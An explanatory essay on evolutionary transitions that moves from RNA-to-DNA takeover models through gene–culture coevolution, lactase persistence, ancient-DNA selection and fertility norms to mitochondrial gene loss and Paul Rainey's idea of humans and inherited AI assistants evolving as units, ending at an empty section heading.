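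The moderate enzyme failed for another reason. Cells without it had an inferior genetic material but kept all their building blocks for RNA, and that advantage outweighed the drawback. DNA took over only when Ma and colleagues made conditions worse for RNA, either by making it a less useful template or by making both molecules break ten times as often, as they might in hotter or more alkaline water. The second change favoured DNA because it was already more stable than RNA. Under those conditions the takeover could spread from a single cell. The cells still contained RNA chromosomes, but most were now copies made from DNA.

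Finally, Ma and colleagues gave the cells a longer genome and more active ribozymes. They also made RNA a poorer template, because they expected longer RNA to be harder to copy. When they switched off the reductase, the system collapsed. The cells could not return to RNA because they now depended on a genome that RNA could not maintain. Removing any one of DNA's three advantages also made the system collapse.

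They built this last stage by hand, so it shows what a cell with a longer genome would depend on but not that genomes would grow. The simulated genomes were also tiny. Four genes went from eight bases to ten and the reductase gene stayed at eight, for a total of 48. By Eigen's formula, an error rate of 0.01 would be too high for 48 bases only if σ were below about 1.6, so the collapse does not confirm the 230-base figure. The more general result is that a takeover can be reversible for a long time and become irreversible once other parts of the organism have evolved to rely on the new carrier.

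### How information came to flow one way

In cells today, the sequence of a gene determines the sequence of a protein, but no process reads a protein back into a gene. Francis Crick called this the central dogma of molecular biology. The usual explanation is chemical, since a folded protein would be very hard to read. *The origin of the central dogma through conflicting multilevel selection* (Takeuchi and Kaneko, 2019) shows that a one-way flow can also evolve between molecules that start out identical.

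The simulated cells contained two types of molecule, P and Q. At first both could act as templates and as catalysts, which speed up reactions, and each could be copied into the other. As in the 2011 simulation, a molecule could not serve as a template while it was acting as a catalyst. Competition between cells favoured molecules that spent more time as catalysts, because their cells grew faster, while competition within a cell favoured molecules that spent less.

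When cells were large and mutations frequent, the two types of molecule diverged. One kept working, while the other stopped and became the template for both. The working type was no longer copied into anything. Although working molecules were usually the majority, Takeuchi and Kaneko found that the common ancestors of the whole population were almost always templates, because the lines of descent through the working molecules had all died out.

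They derived an equation for the change in a type's average catalytic activity, *k*, in each generation. In a simplified form, for type P, it is

Δ*k*P ≈ ωP(βσ²cell − γσ²mol) + ωQβσ²cell

Here ωP and ωQ measure how much each type contributes to future generations. β is the benefit of catalysis to the cell, and γ is the harm to the molecule that provides it. The two σ² terms, unrelated to the σ in Eigen's formula, measure how much catalytic activity varies between cells and between molecules in the same cell. γ appears only in the part multiplied by ωP because catalysing more reduces a P molecule's chances of being copied, but not those of its Q copies.

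Suppose P by chance becomes slightly more active than Q. P is then copied less often, so ωP falls and ωQ rises. The loss of copying now counts less against P's activity and more against Q's, so the gap widens. This continues until one type is active and the other supplies the heredity. If variation between cells is large enough compared with variation inside them, selection between cells dominates and both types remain active.

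The equation contains no chemistry, so P and Q could be RNA and DNA, or RNA and protein. The result helps in judging what it means for a carrier to be subordinated, because the working molecules are indispensable and numerous but contribute nothing to what later generations inherit. But the model has only two roles, while living cells have RNA between DNA and protein. Takeuchi and Kaneko's *Generalizing the central dogma as a cross-hierarchical principle of biology* (2025) lists the effect of this intermediate as an open question.

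### What RNA does today

To make a protein, a cell copies a gene from DNA into messenger RNA. A molecular machine called the ribosome reads the message, while transfer RNAs bring the amino acids. The part of the ribosome that joins the amino acids is RNA, so every protein made on a ribosome is the product of a ribozyme. Lanier and Williams note that only about 65 genes occur in essentially all living things, and that 53 of them, including those for ribosomal RNA, are directly involved in making proteins.

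Some RNA also continues to store heritable information outside the chromosomes of cells. The viruses that cause influenza, measles and polio have RNA genomes, which are copied from RNA to RNA without a DNA stage. Surveys of genetic sequences have found more than 100,000 kinds of RNA virus, most of them known only from those sequences. Viroids, which infect plants, are small loops of bare RNA that encode no proteins. *What viruses tell us about evolution and immunity* describes them and similar elements as the smallest known replicating entities. The plant's own RNA polymerase, which normally reads DNA, copies them.

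RNA viruses may be direct survivors of the RNA world. According to *A Place for Viruses on the Tree of Life*, the current explanation is that their copying machinery is older than cells, while the proteins of their outer shells came from cells later. Forterre suggests instead that the viruses descend from RNA cells that lost out to other cells and survived as their parasites. On either account, an RNA lineage has survived to the present by living off cells that now use DNA.

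RNA's roles have met different fates:

| Role of RNA | Position today | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent store of a cell's genes | DNA does this in every known cell | Eliminated |
| Working copies of genes (messenger RNA) | Essential, and copied from DNA | Retained and subordinated |
| Making proteins (ribosomal and transfer RNA) | Essential, and copied from DNA | Retained and subordinated |
| Genomes of RNA viruses and viroids | Usually copied from RNA, but only inside cells | Retained, and only partly subordinated |

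Proteins, not DNA, took over most of RNA's work as a catalyst, so RNA's loss of that role is not evidence of how a new information carrier affects an old one.

The last row is the hardest to classify. An influenza virus cannot multiply without ribosomes, energy and building blocks from a cell whose genes are in DNA, so to that extent the newer carrier controls whether the older one is copied. But the cell's DNA does not determine the virus's sequence, and the virus diverts the cell's machinery to copy itself. RNA lost its independence completely within the cell's own lineage, but viral RNA can still pass on its own variations and sometimes kill the organism that copies it.

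## Has culture taken control from genes?

DNA took over the genetic information that cells had stored in RNA, which was possible because enzymes could copy RNA into DNA letter for letter. Culture has never taken over the information in DNA this way. Genes still carry the instructions for growing a liver, while culture carries different information in the same people, such as the design of a bicycle. Culture could therefore take over from genes only by taking control. The test is whether what people learn has a greater effect on which genes spread than genes have on what people learn.

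A cultural practice steers genes if it changes which genetic variants leave more copies. It serves genes if it helps people survive and have children, and it opposes them if it spreads even though its followers have fewer children. A practice can do more than one of these.

### A second inheritance system

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) that humans have two systems of inheritance, genes and culture, which evolve together, a view known as dual inheritance theory. In a later passage quoted in *Trust and Cooperation*, they define culture as information that people acquire from others through teaching, imitation and other social means, and that affects their behaviour. They write that "culture would never have evolved unless it could do things that genes can't", and they think the capacity for culture evolved because culture adapts to a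 changing environment faster than genes do.

Human genes pass almost entirely by vertical transmission, from parent to offspring. Culture also passes by horizontal transmission, between people who are not parent and offspring. Children learn their first language from their parents, but they pick up slang from classmates and may later learn a trade from an employer. They also have some choice about whom to copy, but not about which genes they inherit.

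Culture can change much faster as well. Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, compare the time each system takes to pass something on. Human parents are on average two to three decades older than their children, while a person may repeat a piece of news within seconds of hearing it. In a preprint, Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, express the difference with a formula that animal breeders use:

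Δ*Z* = *h*²*S* / *G*

Here Δ*Z* is the change in a trait per unit of time, *h*² is the share of its variation that people inherit, *S* is the strength of selection on it, and *G* is the generation time. Suppose two traits have the same *h*² and *S*, but people pass one to their children after 25 years and the other to their friends after one year. The second trait will change 25 times as fast.

New cultural variants also need not arise at random. A farmer whose seedlings drown can dig a ditch, see that it works and show the neighbours, whereas a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. Biologists call such deliberate improvement guided variation. Culture is also transmitted far less accurately than DNA. Waring and Wood cite a mutation rate of about 11 per cent for culture and 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ per letter per year for DNA, although the ratio of these rates means little because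 their units differ. Greater accuracy was one of DNA's advantages over RNA. Culture gained its influence without being more accurate than DNA, although teachers do correct many of their pupils' mistakes.

Some critics doubt that cultural items are replicators. Gabora and Aerts (2005), in *Distilling the Essence of an Evolutionary Process*, accept that one person can pass a goulash recipe to another more or less intact. But people also acquire racial prejudice from those around them, and nobody can point to the phrase or gesture that transmitted it. People rework ideas to fit what they already believe, and the changes are far from random. Gabora and Aerts conclude that Darwinian mechanisms explain only a small part of cultural change.

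They accept that culture accumulates. They describe a simulation in which agents without genes, births or deaths could invent new movements or imitate their neighbours. All the agents began motionless, and better movements spread until nearly all of them used the best ones. The group did best with about two inventions for every imitation.

This criticism is more damaging to Blackmore's theory, which requires memes that are copied for their own sake, than to dual inheritance theory. Boyd and Richerson never claimed that cultural variants are replicators, and Waring and Wood agree that learners reconstruct what they observe. Culture can affect which genes spread as long as people behave somewhat like those they learned from.

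### Do genes hold culture on a leash?

*The Role of Canalization and Plasticity in the Evolution of Musical Creativity* quotes the biologist Edward O. Wilson's claim in *On Human Nature* (1978) that "the genes hold culture on a leash". On this view, human bodies and inclinations limit what people can pass on. Primates communicate mainly by sight and sound, for example, so human culture consists largely of things people can see or hear.

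Wilson and Charles Lumsden later turned the metaphor into a mathematical theory. Genes help build the brains people learn with, so genes that made people prone to adopt ideas that left them with fewer children would become rarer. Lumsden and Wilson concluded that, in the long run, culture could not undermine the genetic traits that make learning possible. Boyd and Richerson's models have no such built-in limit. In their models, useful culture gives an advantage to people who learn more flexibly, which allows more culture to accumulate, and the cycle repeats.

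The best evidence that genes constrain culture comes from early stone tools. The oldest known tools are about 3.3 million years old, and later toolmakers hardly changed the design for nearly two million years. Archaeologists suspect that the toolmakers' inherited mental abilities held them back. The evidence from more recent culture is weaker. Early humans may have been unable to pronounce "f" and "v" because of the way their teeth met. Languages also tend to acquire words for colours in a similar order, probably because of how human vision works, but this order does not limit how many colour words a language can have.

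Waring and Wood argue that genes' leash on culture has weakened and that culture now drives most of the interaction between the two. They reverse Wilson's metaphor and conclude that culture is now pulling genes "straight off the trail". They cite models in which the human brain tripled in size because larger brains could store more useful culture. They also describe "cultural pre-emption", in which people solve a problem culturally before natural selection can solve it genetically. For example, glasses correct poor eyesight, which weakens selection against genes that contribute to it.

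In their preprint they divide the process into three stages. Wilson's leash describes only the first, when people's genes still limit how much culture they can acquire. In the second, genes and culture reinforce each other. In the third, culture pre-empts genetic change. They think humans entered the third stage recently and are a long way from completing it. They propose to measure progress by the fraction

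*T*ₚ = η²(culture) / (η²(culture) + η²(genes))

where each η² is the share of the differences between people that culture or genes explain. The fraction would be near 0 at the start of the process and near 1 at the end. Waring and Wood concede that the shares are difficult, and perhaps impossible, to determine for a trait such as cooperativeness, and that genes still play an overwhelmingly large part in shaping human traits.

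Even a precise value would not settle who or what is in control, because the fraction measures only differences between people. Culture explains nearly all of why one person speaks Finnish and another speaks Thai, but neither could speak without a human genome.

The pair published their theory in the journal *BioScience* in 2025. In the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, Wood says that cultural evolution "eats genetic evolution for breakfast", and Waring asks whether a person's genes or country matters more for how their life turns out. Country may well matter more for many people, but the question is about well-being, and a good hospital can improve people's lives without reducing the number of genes they pass on.

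In some of their main examples, culture helps people pass on their genes. A Caesarean section can save a mother and child who would otherwise die, and so preserve the genes that made the birth dangerous. A daughter born this way is slightly more likely to need the operation herself. Gestational surrogacy, in which another woman carries a couple's embryo, allows people to have genetic children when they otherwise could not. Both practices also weaken natural selection and make families dependent on medicine. Carmel and colleagues note that not all researchers accept that culture now bypasses genetic evolution.

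Waring and Wood also argue that the cultural group is replacing the human individual as the unit of evolution. Nejad Kourki rejects this because societies rarely reproduce, but culture could influence genes whether or not societies are units of evolution.

### Milk and the ability to digest it

The best-known example of culture changing human genes is the ability of many adults to digest milk. Babies digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Most mammals stop making much lactase as they grow up, but about a third of human adults continue to, a trait called lactase persistence. According to *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, genetic variants that cause it became common independently in Europe and Africa. The usual explanation is that dairy farming came first and gave an advantage to adults who could digest milk.

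Richard Evershed of the University of Bristol led the largest test of this explanation, *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022). The team collected data on 6,899 animal-fat residues in pottery from 554 archaeological sites to map where people had used milk over the past 9,000 years. They compared the map with DNA from more than 1,700 ancient people.

Milk use was already widespread among Europe's early farmers, long before most Europeans could digest milk as adults. The main European variant for this ability, lactase persistence, first appears in a person who lived around 4700–4600 BC, but the trait was not common until about 1000 BC, as the University of Bristol's *Famine and disease drove the evolution of lactose tolerance in Europe* reports. In the meantime, people probably managed by fermenting milk, which removes some of the lactose, according to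 *Palaeoproteomic and genetic insights into millennial-scale dairy consumption in Armenia*.

Once the variant began to spread, selection for it was strong. Evershed's team estimated its advantage at 1.1 to 1.7 per cent per generation across their whole sample, and *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* gives 1.94 per cent. But selection did not increase with milk use. A model in which selection varied with the amount of milk fat in the pots fitted the ancient DNA no better than one with constant selection.

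The team also looked at about 337,000 people in the UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers. About 92 per cent of those without the variant still drank mainly fresh cow's milk. People with the variant did not have noticeably more children, stronger bones or longer lives. In China, where lactase persistence is rare, milk consumption has risen more than 25-fold in five decades.

Evershed and colleagues therefore proposed that drinking milk was dangerous mainly for people who were already starving or ill. Diarrhoea from undigested lactose is unpleasant for a healthy adult but can kill a severely malnourished one. They used swings in population size as a rough measure of famine and the density of settlements as a measure of exposure to disease. The ancient DNA data were 689 times more probable if selection varied with population swings than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable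 if it varied with settlement density.

*1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe* suggests another explanation, that milk helped people get enough calcium. It points to selection during the same period on genes connected with vitamin D, which the skin makes using sunlight and the body needs to absorb calcium. Evershed's data do not rule this out, since a model based on sunlight also fitted them better than one based on milk use.

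On either explanation, dairying influenced human genes by creating conditions in which one variant saved lives. It probably also helped people pass on their genes, since milk was food. In the case of this one habit and this one gene, the gene seems to have had much less influence on culture, since people without the variant started drinking milk in the Stone Age and still drink it now.

### Natural selection since farming

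Ancient DNA can show whether lactase is an exception. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and parts of the Middle East, and from 6,438 modern people. It tested whether each of 9.7 million genetic variants had become steadily more common or rarer over time, beyond what the relationships between these people could explain. This was meant to separate selection from migration, which also changes how common a variant is.

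Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly acted, with a median strength of 0.86 per cent. By their formula, a variant with that advantage takes about 5,500 years to rise from 10 to 20 per cent of the gene pool. Selection on traits related to immunity and metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming. They suggest new diets, larger populations and closer contact with animals as possible reasons, all of which resulted from cultural change.

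This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of cultural pre-emption, in which culture usually solves problems before genes can respond. If that were right, selection should have weakened as people acquired more culture, but farming seems to have created new pressures that culture did not remove. Pre-emption may have become important only later, with modern medicine.

The results do not show that genes adapted to farming in any obvious way. The main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease, in which gluten from wheat damages the gut, rose in frequency from almost zero to about 20 per cent over the past 4,000 years. It may have protected people against some infection. A variant that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose to about 9 per cent and then fell to 3 per cent, perhaps because different diseases became common.

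The number of selected variants also depends on the method. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) studied 7,244 people from five regions of the world and found only 31 clear signals of selection, 24 of them in Europe. Colbran and colleagues attribute the difference in counts between such studies mainly to how strict their tests are, and think many weaker cases probably remain undetected. Of 38 earlier findings outside one complicated immune region, only 18 passed Akbari and colleagues' test.

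In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks says he thinks the larger count confirms a model of accelerating human evolution from nearly twenty years earlier. Akbari and colleagues are more cautious. They think that selection may have increased during the farming era, but that it often changed direction, so many variants never spread to everyone.

Directional selection also accounts for only about 2 per cent of the measured changes in how common genetic variants were. Migration, chance and other kinds of selection account for the rest. Some of that migration had cultural causes, as farmers and herders moved into new land, so 2 per cent is not an upper limit on culture's influence. But the figure shows that the genetic response to new ways of life was a small part of a much larger process.

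### How a norm can spread while lowering fertility

In lactase persistence and the other genetic changes since farming began, culture altered which people had more surviving children, and those people's genes became more common. In the modern fall in fertility, by contrast, people have adopted habits that lead them to have fewer children. The worldwide average fell from about five children per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two by the early 2020s. In South Korea it has fallen below one.

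Women with more schooling have fewer children in most countries. They tend to start families later, have more to lose by leaving work, and spend their youth among teachers and friends who are not their relatives. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, so a strong sex drive no longer ensures that they reproduce. But contraceptive technology doesn't fully explain why births have fallen. In France, they began to fall in the late eighteenth century, long before the pill and about a hundred years before a similar fall in England.

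Part of the decline in fertility may not reduce genetic success, because when most children survive, parents can have fewer and still raise as many adults. But this does not explain why people in many countries now have too few children to replace themselves. Waring and Wood list reduced fertility among the ways culture can harm people's genetic success, provided the behaviour keeps spreading through learning.

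A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose a few people in a large population hold a norm in favour of small families, and have a share *s* fewer children than everyone else. All their children adopt the norm, and each child then persuades β other people on average. Relative to the rest of the population, each holder in one generation is followed by (1 − *s*)(1 + β) holders in the next. While it is rare, the norm grows if

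(1 − *s*)(1 + β) > 1, which is the same as β > *s* / (1 − *s*)

If holders have 30 per cent fewer children, *s* is 0.3 and β must be above 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Every hundred children of holders must then convert at least 43 outsiders between them. If β is zero, the norm passes only from parents to children and can spread only if its holders have more children than other people. A norm that lowers fertility can still spread in this model if enough non-relatives adopt it.

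The order of events also matters. Dawkins's celibate priests have no children who could persuade others, but they can recruit other people's children. If holders of the norm persuade members of the next generation themselves, each holder leaves 1 − *s* children and β recruits, and the norm grows if β is greater than *s*.

| Reduction in children (*s*) | β needed if holders' children do the persuading | β needed if holders do it themselves |
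|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 1 (celibacy) | Impossible | 1 |

A norm of this kind can also spread quickly. In the first version, with *s* = 0.3 and β = 1, it grows from 1 per cent of the population to half in 12 generations, or about 350 years, if persuasion slows in proportion to the share of outsiders remaining. A genetic variant with the median advantage that Akbari and colleagues found would need about 1,070 generations, or 31,000 years.

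In the model, one carrier can spread against the interest of an older one, if "interest" means only having more copies. This does not establish that fertility fell for that reason. Many couples may have smaller families because housing is expensive or children no longer work on farms, not because anyone persuaded them. The model also counts children but not grandchildren, and parents with fewer children may give each a better start and so have more grandchildren than the model implies.

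More importantly, it leaves out what happens after everyone has adopted the norm. If people without the norm only just replaced themselves, the population would then shrink by 30 per cent each generation. After ten generations, less than 3 per cent of the original number would be left to pass the norm on. The norm depends on the human reproduction it reduces, at least for as long as culture needs human minds.

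Genetic resistance to the norm could also evolve. In a population where almost everyone held the norm, people with a gene that made them immune to it would have 43 per cent more children than their neighbours (1/0.7). That is a far larger advantage than lactase persistence gave people in dairying populations. No known gene has anything like this effect, but many genes with small effects could gradually make people more resistant. Cultural resistance could grow faster. The Amish, for example, have large families and keep most of their children in the community, so their norms pass mainly from parents to children.

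### Selection in people alive today

Some evidence suggests that genes are responding to culture. Akbari and colleagues found that genetic variants that now predict more years of schooling became more common in ancient West Eurasia, mostly more than 2,000 years ago. In Iceland over the last century, selection has acted against them. One plausible reason is that the variants make people more likely to stay in education, and people who stay in education have fewer children.

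If that is right, schooling in Iceland is directing genetic evolution, because the variants lose their advantage only where long schooling is available and reduces fertility. But it would also be an example of Wilson's leash, since selection is slowly removing dispositions toward a habit that lowers fertility. This selection would be far too slow to prevent the habit from spreading.

The ancient increase is harder to interpret, because for most of that period nobody went to school. Many of the same variants reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have favoured them for reasons unrelated to learning. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* warns that the results do not mean Europeans evolved to be smarter.

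Other variants show that a cultural change can affect genes only temporarily. Colbran and colleagues estimate that selection for lactase persistence was strong until about 100 generations ago and then declined, which fits the UK Biobank finding that lactase persistence has no effect on family size. But a variant that helps the body make certain fatty acids, probably an adaptation to the plant-heavy diet of farmers, still seems to be under selection in Europe. In their preprint, Waring and Wood expect selection for having children to weaken in the long run, but acknowledge clear evidence that it continues in some populations.

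### How far are genes subordinated?

Cells still copy their genes when they divide, and every child still receives a genome from its biological parents. Without genomes, there would be no brains to learn a language or invent a contraceptive. Genes are therefore fully retained, and unlike RNA, they have kept their main role.

Culture has only partial control over genes, and the degree depends on what is being controlled. Culture now strongly influences how many children people have, and therefore how many copies of human genes there are. It also influences which gene variants become common, but more slowly. It has very little control over gene sequences, which parents pass on without using any cultural record, whereas DNA determines the sequence of messenger RNA.

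Medicine has begun to change this. Some parents already choose among embryos after a genetic test, and gene editing could let people write new variants directly. Waring and Wood note that both are still rare but expect them to become more common as they get cheaper. They speculate that genes may eventually hold only the biological design of human bodies, while culture determines how that design is used and changed. For now, culture can spread even when it reduces genetic fitness, and it can alter the conditions under which genes are copied, but it still depends on people whose genes were not designed.

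## What happens to replicators absorbed into a larger unit, and could humans follow?

A replicator can lose its independence without any change of information carrier. The best-documented example is the mitochondrion, which can no longer live on its own but still stores its few remaining genes in DNA, as its free-living bacterial ancestor did. Some biologists think humans could go through a similar transition in individuality with AI.

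### From bacterium to mitochondrion

The closest living relatives of mitochondria are a group of bacteria called alphaproteobacteria. *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes* (Veeraragavan, Johansen and Johnston, 2024) reviews the generally accepted history, in which another simple cell absorbed the bacterial ancestor of mitochondria. Some studies suggest that this bacterium was at first a parasite that took energy from its host. At that point it still had all the genes it needed to live alone.

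The mitochondrion then lost most of those genes in two ways. If the host already had a gene for the same job, the bacterium's copy could disappear without harm. Other genes moved to the nucleus, where a complex cell keeps most of its DNA. Fragments of mitochondrial DNA still enter the nucleus, often enough for biologists to detect new cases over human generations.

A mitochondrial gene that moves to the nucleus does not usually work straight away. The genetic code may differ slightly between the two, and the gene needs nearby DNA that switches it on. Its protein also needs a chemical label that directs it back into the mitochondrion. For a time the cell can have a copy of the gene in both places. Once the nuclear copy works, the mitochondrial copy can mutate and disappear, and the mitochondrion then depends on the nucleus for that protein.

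Genes are usually safer in the nucleus than in mitochondria. Mitochondria copy their DNA often, and that DNA has less packaging to protect it from damaging chemicals. In most animals, copies of mitochondrial DNA also rarely exchange segments, so harmful mutations tend to build up.

*Massively Convergent Evolution for Ribosomal Protein Gene Content* puts the bacterial ancestor's genome at around 5,000 genes. Living relatives and modern mitochondria have fewer:

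| Genome | Number of genes |
|---|---|
| *Caulobacter crescentus*, a free-living alphaproteobacterium | About 3,800 |
| *Rickettsia prowazekii*, an alphaproteobacterium that lives inside human cells and causes typhus | 834 for proteins |
| Mitochondrion of *Andalucia godoyi*, a jakobid | 100, about 67 of them for proteins |
| Human mitochondrion | 37, 13 of them for proteins |
| Mitochondrion of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium* | 3 for proteins |
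| Mitochondrion of *Chromera velia*, which lives in corals | 2 for proteins |

Jakobids are single-celled organisms with the most gene-rich mitochondria known. Human mitochondria have 13 genes that encode proteins and 24 that encode the RNA molecules used to make those proteins.

Nuclear genes encode more than 99 per cent of the kinds of protein in a human mitochondrion, according to *Unlocking the Complexity of Mitochondrial DNA*. About 800 human genes seem to descend from alphaproteobacteria, but only about 200 of them encode proteins that work in mitochondria. Much of the ancestral bacterium's information has therefore survived, even though mitochondria can no longer build themselves.

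### Why a few genes stayed

Mitochondria still have some genes of their own, which is odd if the nucleus is safer. So do chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae. Chloroplasts and mitochondria descend from different bacteria but have kept similar sets of genes, mostly for proteins that handle energy and for the machinery that makes those proteins. The remaining genes are therefore unlikely to be a random remnant.

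The biochemist John Allen attributes the pattern to a need for local control. Mitochondria and chloroplasts obtain energy by passing electrons along a chain of proteins. If one part of the chain runs faster than the next, stray electrons can react with oxygen and damage the cell. Each structure therefore has to adjust its own supply of proteins to keep the chain balanced.

Allen (2026), in *Why a Chloroplast Needs Its Own Genome Tethered to the Thylakoid Membrane*, illustrates this with an imaginary cell whose 100 chloroplasts have no genes. One runs short of a protein and signals to the nucleus, which makes more. But the nucleus cannot direct the protein to that chloroplast alone, so the other 99 receive too much and start sending their own signals. If each chloroplast has the relevant genes, the one with the shortage can correct it without disturbing the rest.

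Experiments on chloroplasts support part of this account. Chloroplasts taken out of pea cells change which proteins they make when their chemical balance changes, even with no nucleus present to direct the change. The evidence for mitochondria is weaker. *Endosymbiotic theories for eukaryote origin* calls Allen's hypothesis the only satisfactory explanation, but *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* objects that biologists have found no widespread control system of this kind in mitochondria.

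Allen's hypothesis also predicts that a mitochondrion will lose its genome if it stops using oxygen to release energy. *Why Chloroplasts and Mitochondria Contain Genomes* cites two groups of parasites in which this has happened. But most of the lost genes serve that process, so a cell that no longer carries it out would have little use for them whether or not Allen's hypothesis is correct.

A rival explanation is that mitochondria keep the genes for proteins that are hard to deliver from elsewhere in the cell. Many of the proteins that mitochondria still make are hydrophobic (they repel water), and the cell may have trouble importing such proteins or may send them to the wrong membrane. Giannakis and colleagues tested this and other ideas in 2022 by comparing thousands of mitochondrial genomes and dozens of nuclear ones to find which properties of a gene predict whether it stays in the mitochondrion.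 Veeraragavan and colleagues, from the same group, summarise this work.

Genes with hydrophobic products were more likely to stay, as were genes rich in the DNA letters G and C, which bind each other more tightly and may make a gene more stable. So were genes whose protein sat near the centre of the larger structure it helped to form. Neither protein size nor differences in the genetic code had a notable effect.

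These are statistical associations, but models based on them also predicted which genes researchers could successfully move between mitochondrion and nucleus. *The Nitroplast and Its Relatives Support a Universal Model* (Johnston, 2024) extended the test to the nitroplast, a nitrogen-fixing bacterium that has become part of a marine alga.

The two explanations are compatible. A protein at the centre of a structure is a good point from which to control its assembly, as Allen's hypothesis requires. Species that face strong and changing demands, such as those in deserts, also tend to keep more genes in their mitochondria, while parasites keep fewer.

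### Essential but replaceable

Some single-celled organisms that live without oxygen have a shrunken mitochondrion that has lost all its DNA. One is *Giardia*, which causes diarrhoea in people. Nuclear genes encode every protein in its remnant, whose main known function is to assemble clusters of iron and sulphur that other proteins need.

*Monocercomonoides*, which lives in the guts of chinchillas, has lost the remnant too. Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported this in 2016 and found that it makes iron–sulphur clusters differently, using genes its ancestors had apparently acquired from other bacteria. Complete loss is exceptional, and a human cell could not survive it. But this case shows that a part can be essential for more than a billion years and still disappear once something else does its work.

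### How shared reproduction limits conflict

In 2000, the biologist David Queller divided transitions in individuality into two kinds (Bourke 2023, *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*). In a fraternal transition, relatives join together, as cells do in an animal's body, while in an egalitarian transition the partners are unrelated. "Egalitarian" means that each partner goes on reproducing within the new unit, not that the partners have equal influence.

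Relatives can pass on their genes by helping one another. A worker bee, for example, can gain more from raising siblings than from having offspring. The condition for this, known as Hamilton's rule, is

*b* × *r*sib > *c* × *r*off

where *b* is the number of extra siblings a helper raises, *c* is the number of its own offspring it gives up, and each *r* is its relatedness to them. In a body grown from one cell, both values of *r* are 1. In a family with one mother and one father, both are on average one half. In either case they cancel out, and helping pays if *b* is greater than *c*.

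Families still have other conflicts. In many bee species, workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, but other workers stop them. Bourke regards this policing as one of the main things that keep a colony together.

Unrelated partners need another reason to cooperate. Suppose a share *v* of a microbe's new copies are passed to its host's offspring, and the rest infect other hosts. A mutation then reduces the host's offspring by a share *c* but increases infection of other hosts by a share *g*. The mutant spreads if

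(1 − *v*)*g* > *vc*

If *c* is 0.2 and *g* is 0.5, the harmful mutation spreads whenever *v* is below about 0.71. If *v* is 1, transmission is entirely vertical and the mutation cannot spread, because the microbe's lineage can continue only through its host's offspring.

This calculation leaves out competition inside the host. If both parents passed on mitochondria, a fast-copying variant could outnumber the others in the same cell even if it made the cell less healthy. Most species reduce this risk by inheriting mitochondria from only one parent, but this creates a smaller conflict. Plants usually pass on mitochondria through seeds but not pollen, and some mitochondrial mutations stop a plant from making pollen. Many species have evolved nuclear genes that restore pollen production.

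The biologist Jacobus Boomsma has proposed stricter conditions. As Bourke summarises them, a new kind of organism arises only when the founding partners are committed for life and the group admits no outsiders. On this view, open societies, whose members can leave and find partners elsewhere, never become organisms. Bourke thinks that these conditions are important but that Boomsma does not fully explain how they evolve.

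### Is human society becoming an individual?

Some researchers think people have already begun to form larger individuals without AI. Carmel and colleagues describe one proposal in which a whole society gradually becomes a crude organism. In another, Andersson and Czárán call the new unit a "sociont", a closed group of people and its own culture. They think socionts appeared more than half a million years ago, when small bands joined to form tribes.

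The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks people are very unlikely to become parts of a colony like a beehive. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he points out, as Nejad Kourki does, that human societies do not reproduce as units, whereas beehives produce daughter hives.

Rainey also considers how someone might force societies to reproduce. An outside authority would have to assign everyone to a group and forbid people to move or have children between groups. It would then split the groups that met some target and use the resulting groups to replace those that failed. Because individuals would have strong reasons to break such burdensome rules, Rainey thinks the arrangement would last only as long as the authority enforced it.

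### An AI passed from parent to child

Rainey considers a union between people and AI much more likely. Selection can act on human–AI pairs as units only if the pairs vary, reproduce and pass on their differences. Rules imposed from outside could be enough to make this happen, without AI entering human DNA. Rainey calls this idea ecological scaffolding.

He illustrates it with an experiment on two strains of the same bacterium, which differed only in whether they glowed red or green. An equal mixture looked yellow. The experimenters grew mixtures in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of them and started two new mixtures from each of the other 30, using about 100 cells each time. When they chose the survivors at random, the green strain, which grew faster, took over every mixture within 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest mixtures, both strains persisted.

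In this experiment, an outside rule made two independent replicators evolve as a unit but did not make them depend on each other. Rainey expects dependence to evolve if such selection continues, but his support comes from a mathematical model, in which the mixtures stayed balanced even after the rule ended.

The corresponding rule for people would require everyone to have an AI device and copy its contents to a device for each child. The child would then inherit the parents' genes and an AI shaped by a parent's life. Rainey notes that families already do something similar when they hand down phones with their apps and accounts. He suggests that copying from one parent might work best, as it does for mitochondria, and warns that governments or religious groups could tamper with what parents pass on.

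He also answers the objection that the same argument would apply to a hammer. Hammers can affect survival, and families can hand them down, but an AI learns from its user and responds at once, so the two can adapt to each other much faster.

The proposal's main weakness is inheritance. A child who receives a copied assistant may not have children for 25 years or more. By then the assistant's maker will probably have replaced the underlying model many times, for all its users at once. These updates are horizontal transmission and would erase many of the differences between families. A personal record of conversations and preferences could last longer, but it would matter to selection only if it affected how many children people had.

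In the calculation for microbes, *v* would be close to zero for today's AI models, because companies can supply a popular model to millions of people regardless of how many children its existing users have. A model that reduced its users' fertility could therefore still spread, like the small-family norm described earlier.

Selection on such pairs would also be slow. If one version of an inherited AI gave its users 10 per cent more children, and each child inherited an AI from only one parent, that version would take about 48 generations, or roughly 1,400 years, to spread from 1 per cent of people to half.

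### A single AI for everyone

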